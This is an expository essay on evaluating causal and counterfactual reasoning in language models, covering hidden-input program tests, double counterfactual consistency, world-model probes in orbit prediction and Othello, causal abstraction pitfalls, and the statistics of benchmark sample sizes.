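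Questions whose correct answer is a range can make good conflict items. Asked what share of patients a treatment helps, an AI model given only the trial should answer "0.10 to 0.45". Adding severity should change the answer to "0.10 to 0.30", and adding the assumption that the treatment harms no one should change it to 0.10. An AI model that confused the share of patients helped with the average effect would answer 0.10 every time and be right only in the last case.

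For WhatIfBench, the main benchmark in *The Illusion of What If*, Wang and colleagues collected 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Nobody knows the correct answers, so GPT-5.4 grades the explanations. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%. Half of the score measures whether the answer's own text supports each causal step, so a coherent but false story could do well on it. The other half uses a rubric written for each question. The scores may be a fair measure of how well an LLM explains itself, although it is not ideal that the grader and the top-scoring model come from the same developer.

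### Arithmetic in another base

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for tasks that change a familiar rule. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4 to do arithmetic in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100 because each column adds up to nine and carries a one. In base 10 the answer is 89.

Vashishtha and colleagues point out that this is an intervention, do(base = 9), with no past case and no hidden condition to infer. They make the same objection to CounterBench, the test on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. Its questions state all the relevant facts, so they leave no hidden condition to infer.

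Altered-rule tasks are still useful because they show whether an AI model can apply a procedure under unfamiliar conditions or only in the version it has seen most often. An answer of 89 to a base-9 problem would suggest that the model was using base 10 out of habit. But a model could do base-9 arithmetic very well and still fail to work out Ravi's service fee.

Some counterfactual questions have no clear answer. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates counterfactual reasoning with the question "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" The premise contradicts arithmetic, and the question doesn't specify which other facts about numbers should change. A structural causal model removes this ambiguity by specifying which equation is replaced and keeping the others.

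### Programs with hidden inputs

For their main test, Vashishtha and colleagues generated short Python programs with a visible input, x, and one or more hidden inputs. The LLM sees the program and the output of one run, and must work out what the output would have been for a different x with the hidden inputs unchanged. In a paired interventional question, the LLM is told the hidden inputs.

Several hidden values may fit the same run. Suppose r is a whole number from 1 to 6, and a program returns the remainder of r divided by 4 if x is below 5, and x + r otherwise. If it returned 2 for x = 3, then r was 2 or 6. For x = 10 it would have returned 12 or 16, and a complete answer lists both. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the LLM gave exactly the right set of answers:

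| System | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect on the interventional versions, so they could run these programs forwards. They had difficulty working backwards from the output. The same difficulty appeared in word problems like Ravi's, where hiding the fee lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.1% to 68.6% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 95.1% to 82.2%.

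This is good evidence that questions without a hidden condition overstate how well these LLMs handle counterfactuals. It is less clear that the gap measures causal understanding, because running a program backwards is often harder than running it forwards, and the counterfactual version may also require several answers instead of one. Testers could test for these difficulties separately by first asking only for the possible values of r. An LLM that found them all but then changed r along with x would be making a causal mistake, while one that couldn't find them might just be bad at algebra.

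Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the LLMs' written reasoning, and they count trying every possible hidden value as a failure of planning. But trying them all and keeping those that reproduce the observed output is a valid way to do the first step. So the low planning scores partly reflect a preference for elegant solutions.

Training on the simple branching programs helped, but how much the improvement carried over to other kinds of programs depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.9% to 67.8% on new simple branching programs. Its score also rose from 17.9% to 36.3% on programs with three hidden inputs, but only from 3.3% to 8.1% on programs with while loops. When the same model was instead trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, it scored 59.0% on simple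 branching programs and 2.1% on while loops.

All these LLMs date from 2025 or earlier. An agent that can run code could solve many of the problems by trying every hidden value, so testing current systems would require a harder version.

### Undoing an imagined change

Lin and colleagues' method, double counterfactual consistency, doesn't need an answer key. The LLM answers a question, then invents a change to it and answers again. It then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match.

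In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a small open-weight LLM, calculated that 25 were OLED. It then generated a scenario in which a promotion sold 5 more smart TVs but the total stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED sets. Cancelling the promotion brought the answer back to 25.

Phi-4 failed on another problem, where Sophie has 62 toys, including 8 stuffed animals, and has to work out how many are bouncy balls. It answered 14 for the original problem and 22 for a version with 70 toys. When it restored the total to 62, it also reduced the stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and got 16. That was the right answer to the question it had written, so the mistake was in reversing the change. A tester who wrote the changes could tell such mistakes apart from errors in calculation.

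The researchers tested six small LLMs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most were accurate more often than consistent. On short Python problems, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that the LLMs had memorised GSM8K answers, although some of the inconsistency could come from badly reversed changes, as with Sophie's toys.

Sampling until the first and third answers agreed took about four attempts on average. It improved accuracy for most of the LLMs on altered GSM8K problems but had mixed effects on altered Python problems.

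However, an LLM can be consistent and wrong. In another problem, Randolph is 55 and Sydney is 50. Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise the answer is 0. A small Llama model that Lin and colleagues had deliberately trained for too long on consistency answered 55, after wrongly treating 55 as at least 63. It then failed to reverse the change it had made to the problem, and answered 55 again. Its first and third answers matched, but the correct answer was 0.

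Consistency is necessary, because answers that follow from one correct causal model can't contradict each other, but it isn't sufficient, because a wrong causal model or simple repetition can also produce consistent answers. In Lin and colleagues' usual setup, the LLM can see its first answer when it writes the third. They suggest running the steps separately when this matters. Checking the middle answer against a known solution would also help, since an LLM that only repeats itself would get it wrong.

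### Effects along a chain

*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) checks both consistency and correctness. In its puzzle, each guest at a party is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. Xinyu's happiness can affect Yasmin's only through Celine's.

Suppose Xinyu's happiness determines Celine's at 40% of parties, and Celine's happiness determines Yasmin's at 50%. If these two effects are independent, and one guest's happiness never makes another unhappy, then Xinyu's happiness determines Yasmin's at 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of parties. These percentages are the same kind of share as b in the hospital example. Here the tester can calculate them exactly, because they can run the same party with Xinyu happy and with Xinyu unhappy.

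The researchers asked seven LLMs yes-or-no questions about many parties and used the answers to estimate the effects. They counted an LLM as correct on an effect if at least 90% of 1,000 estimates were within 10% of the true value. Only OpenAI's o1 got every effect right and combined them consistently.

GPT-4o's errors were more informative. When the prompt included worked examples, more than 77% of its estimates for parts of the chain were accurate on average, and so were more than 95% of the products of those estimates. But none of its 1,000 direct estimates of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin was accurate, even though its answers about the parts implied the correct answer. A test of only the separate links would not have revealed this failure.

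Conversely, an LLM's answers can be consistent with each other but wrong. If they implied effects of 80% for Xinyu on Celine, 50% for Celine on Yasmin and 40% for Xinyu on Yasmin, they would be consistent, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but two of the three would be twice their true size. Answers that implied no effect anywhere would also be consistent. Consistent answers let an outsider recover a causal model, but the tester still has to compare that model with the truth.

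The study covers one small puzzle and LLMs from 2024 or earlier, so o1's success is weak evidence of how it would do on larger problems. Maasch and colleagues describe success on such tasks as necessary but not sufficient for showing that LLMs can reason.

### Are counterfactuals the highest test?

Counterfactuals are at the top of Pearl's hierarchy, so they seem like the best test of whether an AI model has grasped a mechanism.

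The main objection to counterfactual tests is that, by the causal hierarchy theorem, some counterfactual questions usually can't be settled even with the results of every possible experiment. A tester who accepts only one answer to such a question is testing whether the AI model makes the same assumption as the tester, such as that a drug never harms anyone. The assumption may be justified, for example by biological knowledge of how the drug works, but then the tester should state it in the question.

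This objection is convincing against tests that require a single number when the data only narrow the answer to a range. It is much weaker against tests in simulated worlds, where the tester can rerun the same case, or against tests that accept the range as the answer.

The hierarchy also ranks questions by the information they require, not by their difficulty. Calculating Ravi's bill takes only school algebra, while many of the methods that LaLonde tried couldn't accurately estimate the effect of job training from survey data. Like the CausalDS stories, the catering, programming and party problems describe how the system works, so a correct answer doesn't show that the LLM could have learned this for itself.

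Counterfactual tests can add evidence about individual cases. Suppose fees vary between caterers and average $2 per tray. An AI model that always used the average would correctly predict the mean bill for 11 trays across all caterers, so it could pass an interventional test. But it would calculate that 11 trays would have cost Ravi $665.28, which is $16.50 too much.

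## Can retraining a model or looking inside it show what it has learned?

In a 1947 review, Koopmans complained that Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell's statistical study of business cycles had stopped at the stage astronomy reached with Johannes Kepler. Kepler had found regularities in the planets' motion, such as that each follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them with laws that also cover tides and falling objects. The difference matters when something disturbs the system. If a passing star pulls a planet off its ellipse, Newton's laws still give the new path, which the old ellipse no longer describes.

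### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this contrast experimentally. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

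Fitting ellipses could produce the same accuracy. To look for Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer, which means that they continued its training on a new task. It now had to predict the force between a planet and its sun,

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

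The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the gravitational force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

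Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set. The five formulas may only show that many odd formulas fit the same bad predictions about equally well. The failure to recover Newton's law is better established.

The comparison also favors the simple learner, which received each planet's mass directly. The transformer could not infer that mass from the planet's path, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is proportionally harder to move. This is probably not the main reason the transformer failed, however. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes mass from the problem. They also trained a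 transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The implied law was still wrong, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's position, speed and mass, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that did not rely on any one of them. Their "inductive bias probe" checks how a model extrapolates from a small amount of data that several patterns could fit.

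The simplest version uses an agent that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The AI model first learns to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing a position. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a model that tracks position should treat them alike. The probe has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
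2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 lists of moves with these labels.
3. Record the labels that the copy gives to other lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

One score measures how consistently the copies give the same label to two lists that end at the same position. The other measures how well they tell apart lists that end at different positions. On both, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The probe needs both scores because a model that gave every list the same label would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

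On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both always predicted legal moves, so the difference was not visible in their accuracy on the original task.

For the orbits, the researchers used random weighted sums of the planet's true state as labels and compared the transformer with a learner that saw the state directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

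Running the full probe on commercial LLMs was impractical, so Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a smaller test. Each LLM saw a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict it for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

The task could be solved with Newton's law. In one prompt, the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The planet's squared distance from the sun is 728 there and 657 at a later point, so the law predicts an outcome of 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728/657, or about 3.22 × 10⁻⁵, at the later point. These LLMs could certainly have stated the law if asked, but they either did not recognise that it applied or could not carry out hundreds of calculations in text. This is evidence that knowing a law and using it are different abilities, though a current agent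 that can run code might do much better.

### Was the transformer set up to fail?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained transformer, a linear decoder, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values, recovered the coordinates from the bins' representations with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a transformer without a good map of space cannot work out distances, let alone forces.

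This is a plausible part of the explanation. But the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had access to much better spatial information than the decoder found.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simulated orbits, with coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the transformers to correct for these errors. With the best settings, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins for every amount of data the researchers tried.

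These transformers still did not represent forces precisely. That changed when the researchers shortened the window, the number of past positions the transformer could see:

| Window | R² for decoding the force | R² for decoding the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Under Newton's laws, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict its next one. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line and reach (1.020, 0.199) after another 0.2 units. In these simulations the sun's pull at that distance is 1, which shifts the planet 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), so it stays on the circle.

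The study shows that an ordinary transformer can represent a very close approximation of gravitational force, so the first experiment does not show a general limit of transformers. However, Liu and colleagues had to use some prior knowledge of the answer. They chose a window of two because, under Newton's laws, the next position depends on the previous two. They also gave every sun the same mass. A window of two could not have worked on the original data, where the suns' masses varied tenfold, because two positions alone are not enough to determine the mass.

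The ellipse-fitting transformer had the longer window and made better predictions, so a developer who chose the most accurate version would also have missed the force-based one.

It is also unclear whether the transformer with the short window *uses* the force. The horizontal and vertical parts of the force are almost exactly a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a decoder might find them in any network that keeps two positions and accurately predicts the third. That would not explain why the decoder also recovered the force's overall size. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test or change the represented force to see whether the predicted position moved. They could also give a simulated planet a sudden push. A transformer that works from forces should predict accurately again once it has two positions from after the push, while an ellipse fitter should take longer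 because its window would still contain dozens of positions from the old orbit.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers had already run this kind of editing test on a board game. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the lists of moves from 20 million random games. It never saw a board or the rules, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions in new games were illegal. There are four opening moves in Othello, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model could not have been reciting games from memory.

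A decoder could read the state of each board square from Othello-GPT's internal activity with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. But this does not show that the network uses the information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares such decoding to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. A powerful enough instrument might manage it, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

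Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the network's activity until the decoder's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of moves wrongly included or left out from 2.68 per position to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

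The original decoder needed a nonlinear calculation, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear one was enough with the right categories. A linear decoder for "black, white or empty" was right about 75% of the time, while one for "mine, yours or empty" reached 99.6%. Othello-GPT apparently represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. The researchers could then flip a disc in this representation by adding a single vector to the network's activity at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

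Othello-GPT probably doesn't rely only on its internal board representation to predict legal moves. In the second half of a game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions in late positions, so it may combine the board with simpler rules.

### A board that does not carry over

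Vafa and colleagues ran their probe on Othello too, and concluded that networks trained on the game do not use the board as a basis for new tasks. They trained their own networks rather than using Othello-GPT. They also tested three practical tasks whose answers depend only on the board. For the transformer, the results before and after it learned to predict moves were:

| Test after fine-tuning | No Othello training | Trained on Othello moves |
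|---|---|---|
| Treats equal boards alike | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Tells different boards apart | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The last three rows are hard to reconcile with the claim that the networks ignore the board. Learning to predict moves cut the transformer's errors on the first practical task from about 25% to 4%. The probe scores are also hard to interpret because a transformer that had never seen a game scored higher on one of them than a trained one. It may have relied on which moves were in the list, because the researchers built all the test positions from the same ten moves in different orders.

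Vafa and colleagues report that the probe predicts success on the practical tasks, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96 for accuracy, but they give only the size of these correlations, not the sign. When recalculated from the published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlations are almost exactly the same size but negative, meaning that networks with better combined probe scores tended to do worse. A single untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this negative relationship. The data therefore do not support using the probe to forecast how well an Othello network will transfer.

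A network can use a board representation to choose moves and still score badly on the probe, because the two tests measure different things. Editing shows that information about individual squares affects the predicted moves. The probe assigns a random label to every board, so two boards that differ by one disc may have opposite labels. If the network has a separate value for each square, it can easily learn to count black discs by adding over the squares. To learn random labels, it needs a new rule for complicated combinations of squares. It gets only 100 examples, and may instead learn some other feature that happens to fit them.

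One such feature is the set of legal moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when the boards had different legal moves and 0.46 when they had the same ones. The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba, a network with a different design, to draw the board. Even when it drew the wrong board, that board often had the right legal moves. These networks may track the board mainly where it affects the next move, which is all their training rewarded.

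### Matching a network to any algorithm

The Othello researchers looked for representations of individual board squares. Causal abstraction is a more ambitious approach that tests whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must classify the pairs as alike or not, where "alike" means that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

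To test for this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on two inputs. In the first, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is no. In the second, the left pair does not match. The researcher then copies the activity that supposedly stores whether the left pair matches from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now treat both pairs as non-matching and answer yes.

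The stored result is rarely in a single neuron, so researchers train a map that transforms the network's activity to locate it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map's complexity, this test can succeed for any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task too, that it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that every layer preserves the full input and can still lead to any output. Because the activity then identifies the exact input, a flexible map can run the algorithm itself to work out the answer after the swap, then choose activity that makes the network give that answer.

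This also happened in practice, even without assuming that the network can do the task. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tried to match small language models to an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a complex map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

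The perfect match broke down when the training and test sentences used different names. This suggests, as a first safeguard, fitting the map on one kind of input and testing it on another. Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because the complex maps passed that test.

This objection applies less to the Othello evidence, because its decoders were trained only to read the squares, not to produce particular moves. If the decoders had picked up only side effects of the model's computation, changing those side effects would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves, especially on boards that legal play can't reach.

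### Linear maps can mislead too

Another reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations and other linear transformations, because they are much less able than complex maps to carry out the algorithm themselves. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can find variables that a network does not use.

Their main example is a false rule of English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose a language model's activity contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and does not affect the verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both.

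The same activity can also be described with the numbers g and v = n − 2g, which is a linear change of coordinates. For "the man", g = −1 and v = 1. If a researcher replaces g with the value from "the woman" and leaves v alone, then n becomes v + 2g = 3, and the model produces a plural verb. The reverse swap makes n equal to −5, which produces a singular verb. The apparent effect of gender on the verb comes entirely from the choice of coordinates.

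The researchers trained maps that found links like this in real language models. One was in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so a one carries over to the tens. A map seemed to locate this carried digit, because swapping in the value from a sum with no carry tended to change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers removed the two directions the map had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.1%. Other parts of the model could have compensated, but this is strong evidence that Llama does not need the supposed carry variable to add.

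A second warning sign was visible in the model's activity before the edit. For a real grammatical rule, activity for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false rule, the difference between masculine and feminine subjects was at right angles to the direction that controlled the verb, so the edit had to push the activity somewhere those sentences would not normally put it.

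### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map between them is very complicated, because the map still lets someone control the network. They compare the 2025 theorem to Richens and Everitt's result about recovering a causal model from an agent's choices, which also leaves open how the agent represents anything. But they deny that every such map provides a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs and after further training.

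For example, suppose a network compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results. Once it can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, it should handle pairs of arrows in the same way. If it fails, the algorithm describes at most how it handles shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which internal variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer new variants of a task correctly.

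I find this reply the most convincing because it makes claims about the network's internals falsifiable. It also connects those claims to retraining. If an internal variable really holds the state of the board, it should help predict which new tasks the network will learn quickly.

The hospital example could provide such a test. Suppose a researcher uses questions where the share of severe patients is 50% or 70% to find activity in an LLM that appears to store that share. Replacing the stored 50% with 70% should change the predicted recovery rate under universal treatment from 0.65 to 0.55. Copying in the activity from a prompt with 20% severe patients, a value not used to fit the map, should change the answer to 0.80. Removing the activity should make the LLM's answers much less accurate. If the researcher also asks how many beds to reserve for severe patients, the same edit should change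 that answer too, even though the map wasn't fitted to questions about beds.

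## Which tests rule out which explanations, and how much data do they need?

Suppose an AI model says that 65% of the hospital's patients would recover if everybody received the treatment. At least five explanations could account for this correct answer:

- Recalled fact: the example was in the model's training text.
- Text shortcut: the model picked up a cue in the wording or the order of the numbers.
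- Correct use of association: the model calculated the recovery rate among treated patients, using records from the coin-flip trial, where that rate equals the effect of treating everybody.
- Local rule: the model took the plain average of 0.9 for mild patients and 0.4 for severe ones, which works whenever half of the patients are severe.
- Causal model: the model weighted each rate by that group's share of all patients.

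The table shows when each kind of test can separate a causal model from the other four explanations.

| Rival to a causal model | Intervention | New regime | Counterfactual | Retraining | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | If the system is new | If the regime is new | If the case is new | Partly | If edits work for new values |
| Text shortcut | On conflict items | On conflict items | On conflict items | Partly | If edits work for new wordings |
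| Correct use of association | If there is confounding | If the association shifts | If the case is unusual | Rarely | If the edit targets the right variable |
| Local rule | Rarely | Outside the rule's range | Rarely | Partly | Partly |

An intervention test could cover a thousand hospitals and still not detect that a model is using the local rule if half of the patients in every hospital are severe cases. To expose the rule, a new regime has to change the share of severe patients, which the rule doesn't take into account. If 70% of patients are severe, the rule still gives 0.65, but the correct answer is 0.55. Reversing the doctors' treatment policy would not help, because the effect of treating everybody would still be 0.65. Counterfactual tests have the same weakness. An AI model might get Ravi's catering bill right only because the hidden fee is a fixed amount per tray.

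Retraining changes the AI model, so it may have learned the mechanism during the test. Comparing how fast it and an untrained copy learn a new task helps, because stored answers to old questions should give it little advantage. But a model that had learned only the correlations among severity, treatment and recovery would also learn many new hospital tasks faster than the untrained copy, so fast learning is weak evidence that its knowledge is causal.

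An internal test has to edit a variable that the two explanations use differently. Both the associational and the causal calculation need the share of severe patients, so editing that share would change the answer either way. The doctors' treatment policy is a better target because it affects the recovery rate among treated patients but not the result of treating everybody. If editing the AI model's stored version of the policy changes its answer about treating everybody, the model is probably using the association.

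Internal tests can also go wrong when all the candidate explanations share a false assumption, as they did for the digit-reading networks with a hidden second route. When Khanzadeh and colleagues tested those networks with random interventions, instead of ones on which the candidates disagreed, they found the candidates were wrong in 97% of runs.

### How strongly a result favours one explanation

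The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is 1, the result favours neither explanation, even if it looks impressive.

GPT-4 scored 62% on CLADDER in 2023, and the smaller LLaMA scored 44%. According to Yu and Zhou's Caliper paper, larger LLMs might reason better about causes, or they might just know more about familiar topics such as smoking and cancer. Both explanations predict the larger model to score higher, so the gap alone does little to distinguish them.

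Now consider a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items, of which 100 are conflict items. One AI model always follows a shortcut, which gives the right answer on every ordinary item and the wrong one on every conflict item. Another reasons causally but slips on 10% of items of both kinds. On average they score:

| | 900 ordinary items | 100 conflict items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut follower | 100% | 0% | 90% |
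| Causal reasoner with slips | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The overall scores would still match if the tester wrote 10,000 items with the same mix. The shortcut follower would look better on the ordinary items alone.

A single correct answer to a conflict item rules out an AI model that follows the shortcut without exception. More realistically, a shortcut follower and a causal reasoner might each slip 10% of the time, so the shortcut follower would get 10% of conflict items right by accident. Each correct answer to a conflict item then favours causal reasoning by 9 to 1 (0.9/0.1), and each wrong answer favours the shortcut by the same ratio. A correct answer to an ordinary item has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, so it favours neither.

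If the AI model gets nine out of ten conflict items right, the combined ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. The same result favours causal reasoning over random guessing by only about 40 to 1:

(0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5) ≈ 40

Someone who initially thought guessing was 20 times as likely as causal reasoning should now favour causal reasoning by about 2 to 1.

These ratios hold only if the items are independent. Each ratio also compares only two explanations, so the 43 million to 1 ratio is not evidence against a different shortcut that gives the right answers to the same ten items.

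### A thousand items can be worth 169

Benchmarks often generate many questions from a few causal graphs. If an AI model misreads a graph, it may get several of that graph's questions wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

Suppose 1,000 items come from 20 graphs, with 50 items each, and the correlation between scores on two items from the same graph is 0.1. This multiplies the variance of the average score by the "design effect":

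1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

The effective sample is 1,000/5.9, or about 169 independent items. For an AI model that scores 90%, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.9 to 4.5 points. Writing more questions about the same graphs barely helps:

| Items | Graphs | Items per graph | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 169 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 714 |

With 20 graphs and this correlation, the effective sample size can never exceed 200. The 100 conflict items, spread over the same 20 graphs, have an effective sample size of about 71.

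Correlations in real data can be much higher. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how LLMs edit code, ran 13 replicates of each task. Its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so in the worst case 13 replicates gave little more information than one. The study concludes that more tasks would have increased its statistical power, but more replicates would not.

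Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem with DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times as large as the one that treated the questions as independent. Calculating standard errors by cluster fixes this. The clusters are passages in DROP and graphs in the tests discussed here.

The pattern of errors also helps distinguish explanations. NIST's 2026 publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compares two tasks on which LLMs averaged about 83% accuracy. On word problems about simple tables, accuracy varied more between questions, but less between repeated attempts at the same question, than it did on questions about logical validity. In a causal test, more variation between questions would suggest a rule that works for some systems and fails for others, while more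 variation between attempts would fit random errors in reasoning.

NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about causal reasoning are almost always about the wider population, so their margins of error must include the uncertainty from sampling questions and, if the claim extends to new graphs, from sampling graphs.

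### Planning a paired comparison

Many causal tests compare two versions of the same question, such as one with familiar variable names and one with placeholders. Analysing the change on each question removes much of the variation in difficulty. For an 80% chance of detecting an average change of δ at the 5% significance level, the number of independent questions needed is about

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

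where V is the variance of the per-question changes.

Suppose renaming makes 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Then V = 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the test needs about 463 questions, each asked in both versions. If the two versions used different questions, each would need about 1,091. If each graph supplies 50 questions and the changes within a graph have a correlation of 0.1, the paired test needs 463 × 5.9, or about 2,700 questions from 55 graphs.

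The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the explanations' predictions are. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two AI models takes about 969 independent questions under plausible assumptions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. But 12 independent conflict items can distinguish a causal reasoner with 90% accuracy from a guesser. If passing requires 10 correct answers, the reasoner passes 89% of the time and the guesser 2%.

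A tester may instead want to show that renaming makes no difference. Failing to find a significant drop is not enough. With 463 questions and the same variance, an observed drop of one point is compatible with a true change between a gain of 2.5 points and a loss of 4.5. An equivalence test requires the tester to choose, before seeing the results, the largest change that would not matter, such as three points either way. The AI model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within those limits.

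### Repeated answers, prompts and multiple comparisons

LLMs can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated sampling reduces only prediction noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited repeats would reduce it only to about 6.6 points.

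Setting the LLM's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero is not a good substitute. Miller shows that this can triple the variance that comes from the choice of questions, because the LLM may then always be right on questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always be wrong on those it used to get right 40% of the time.

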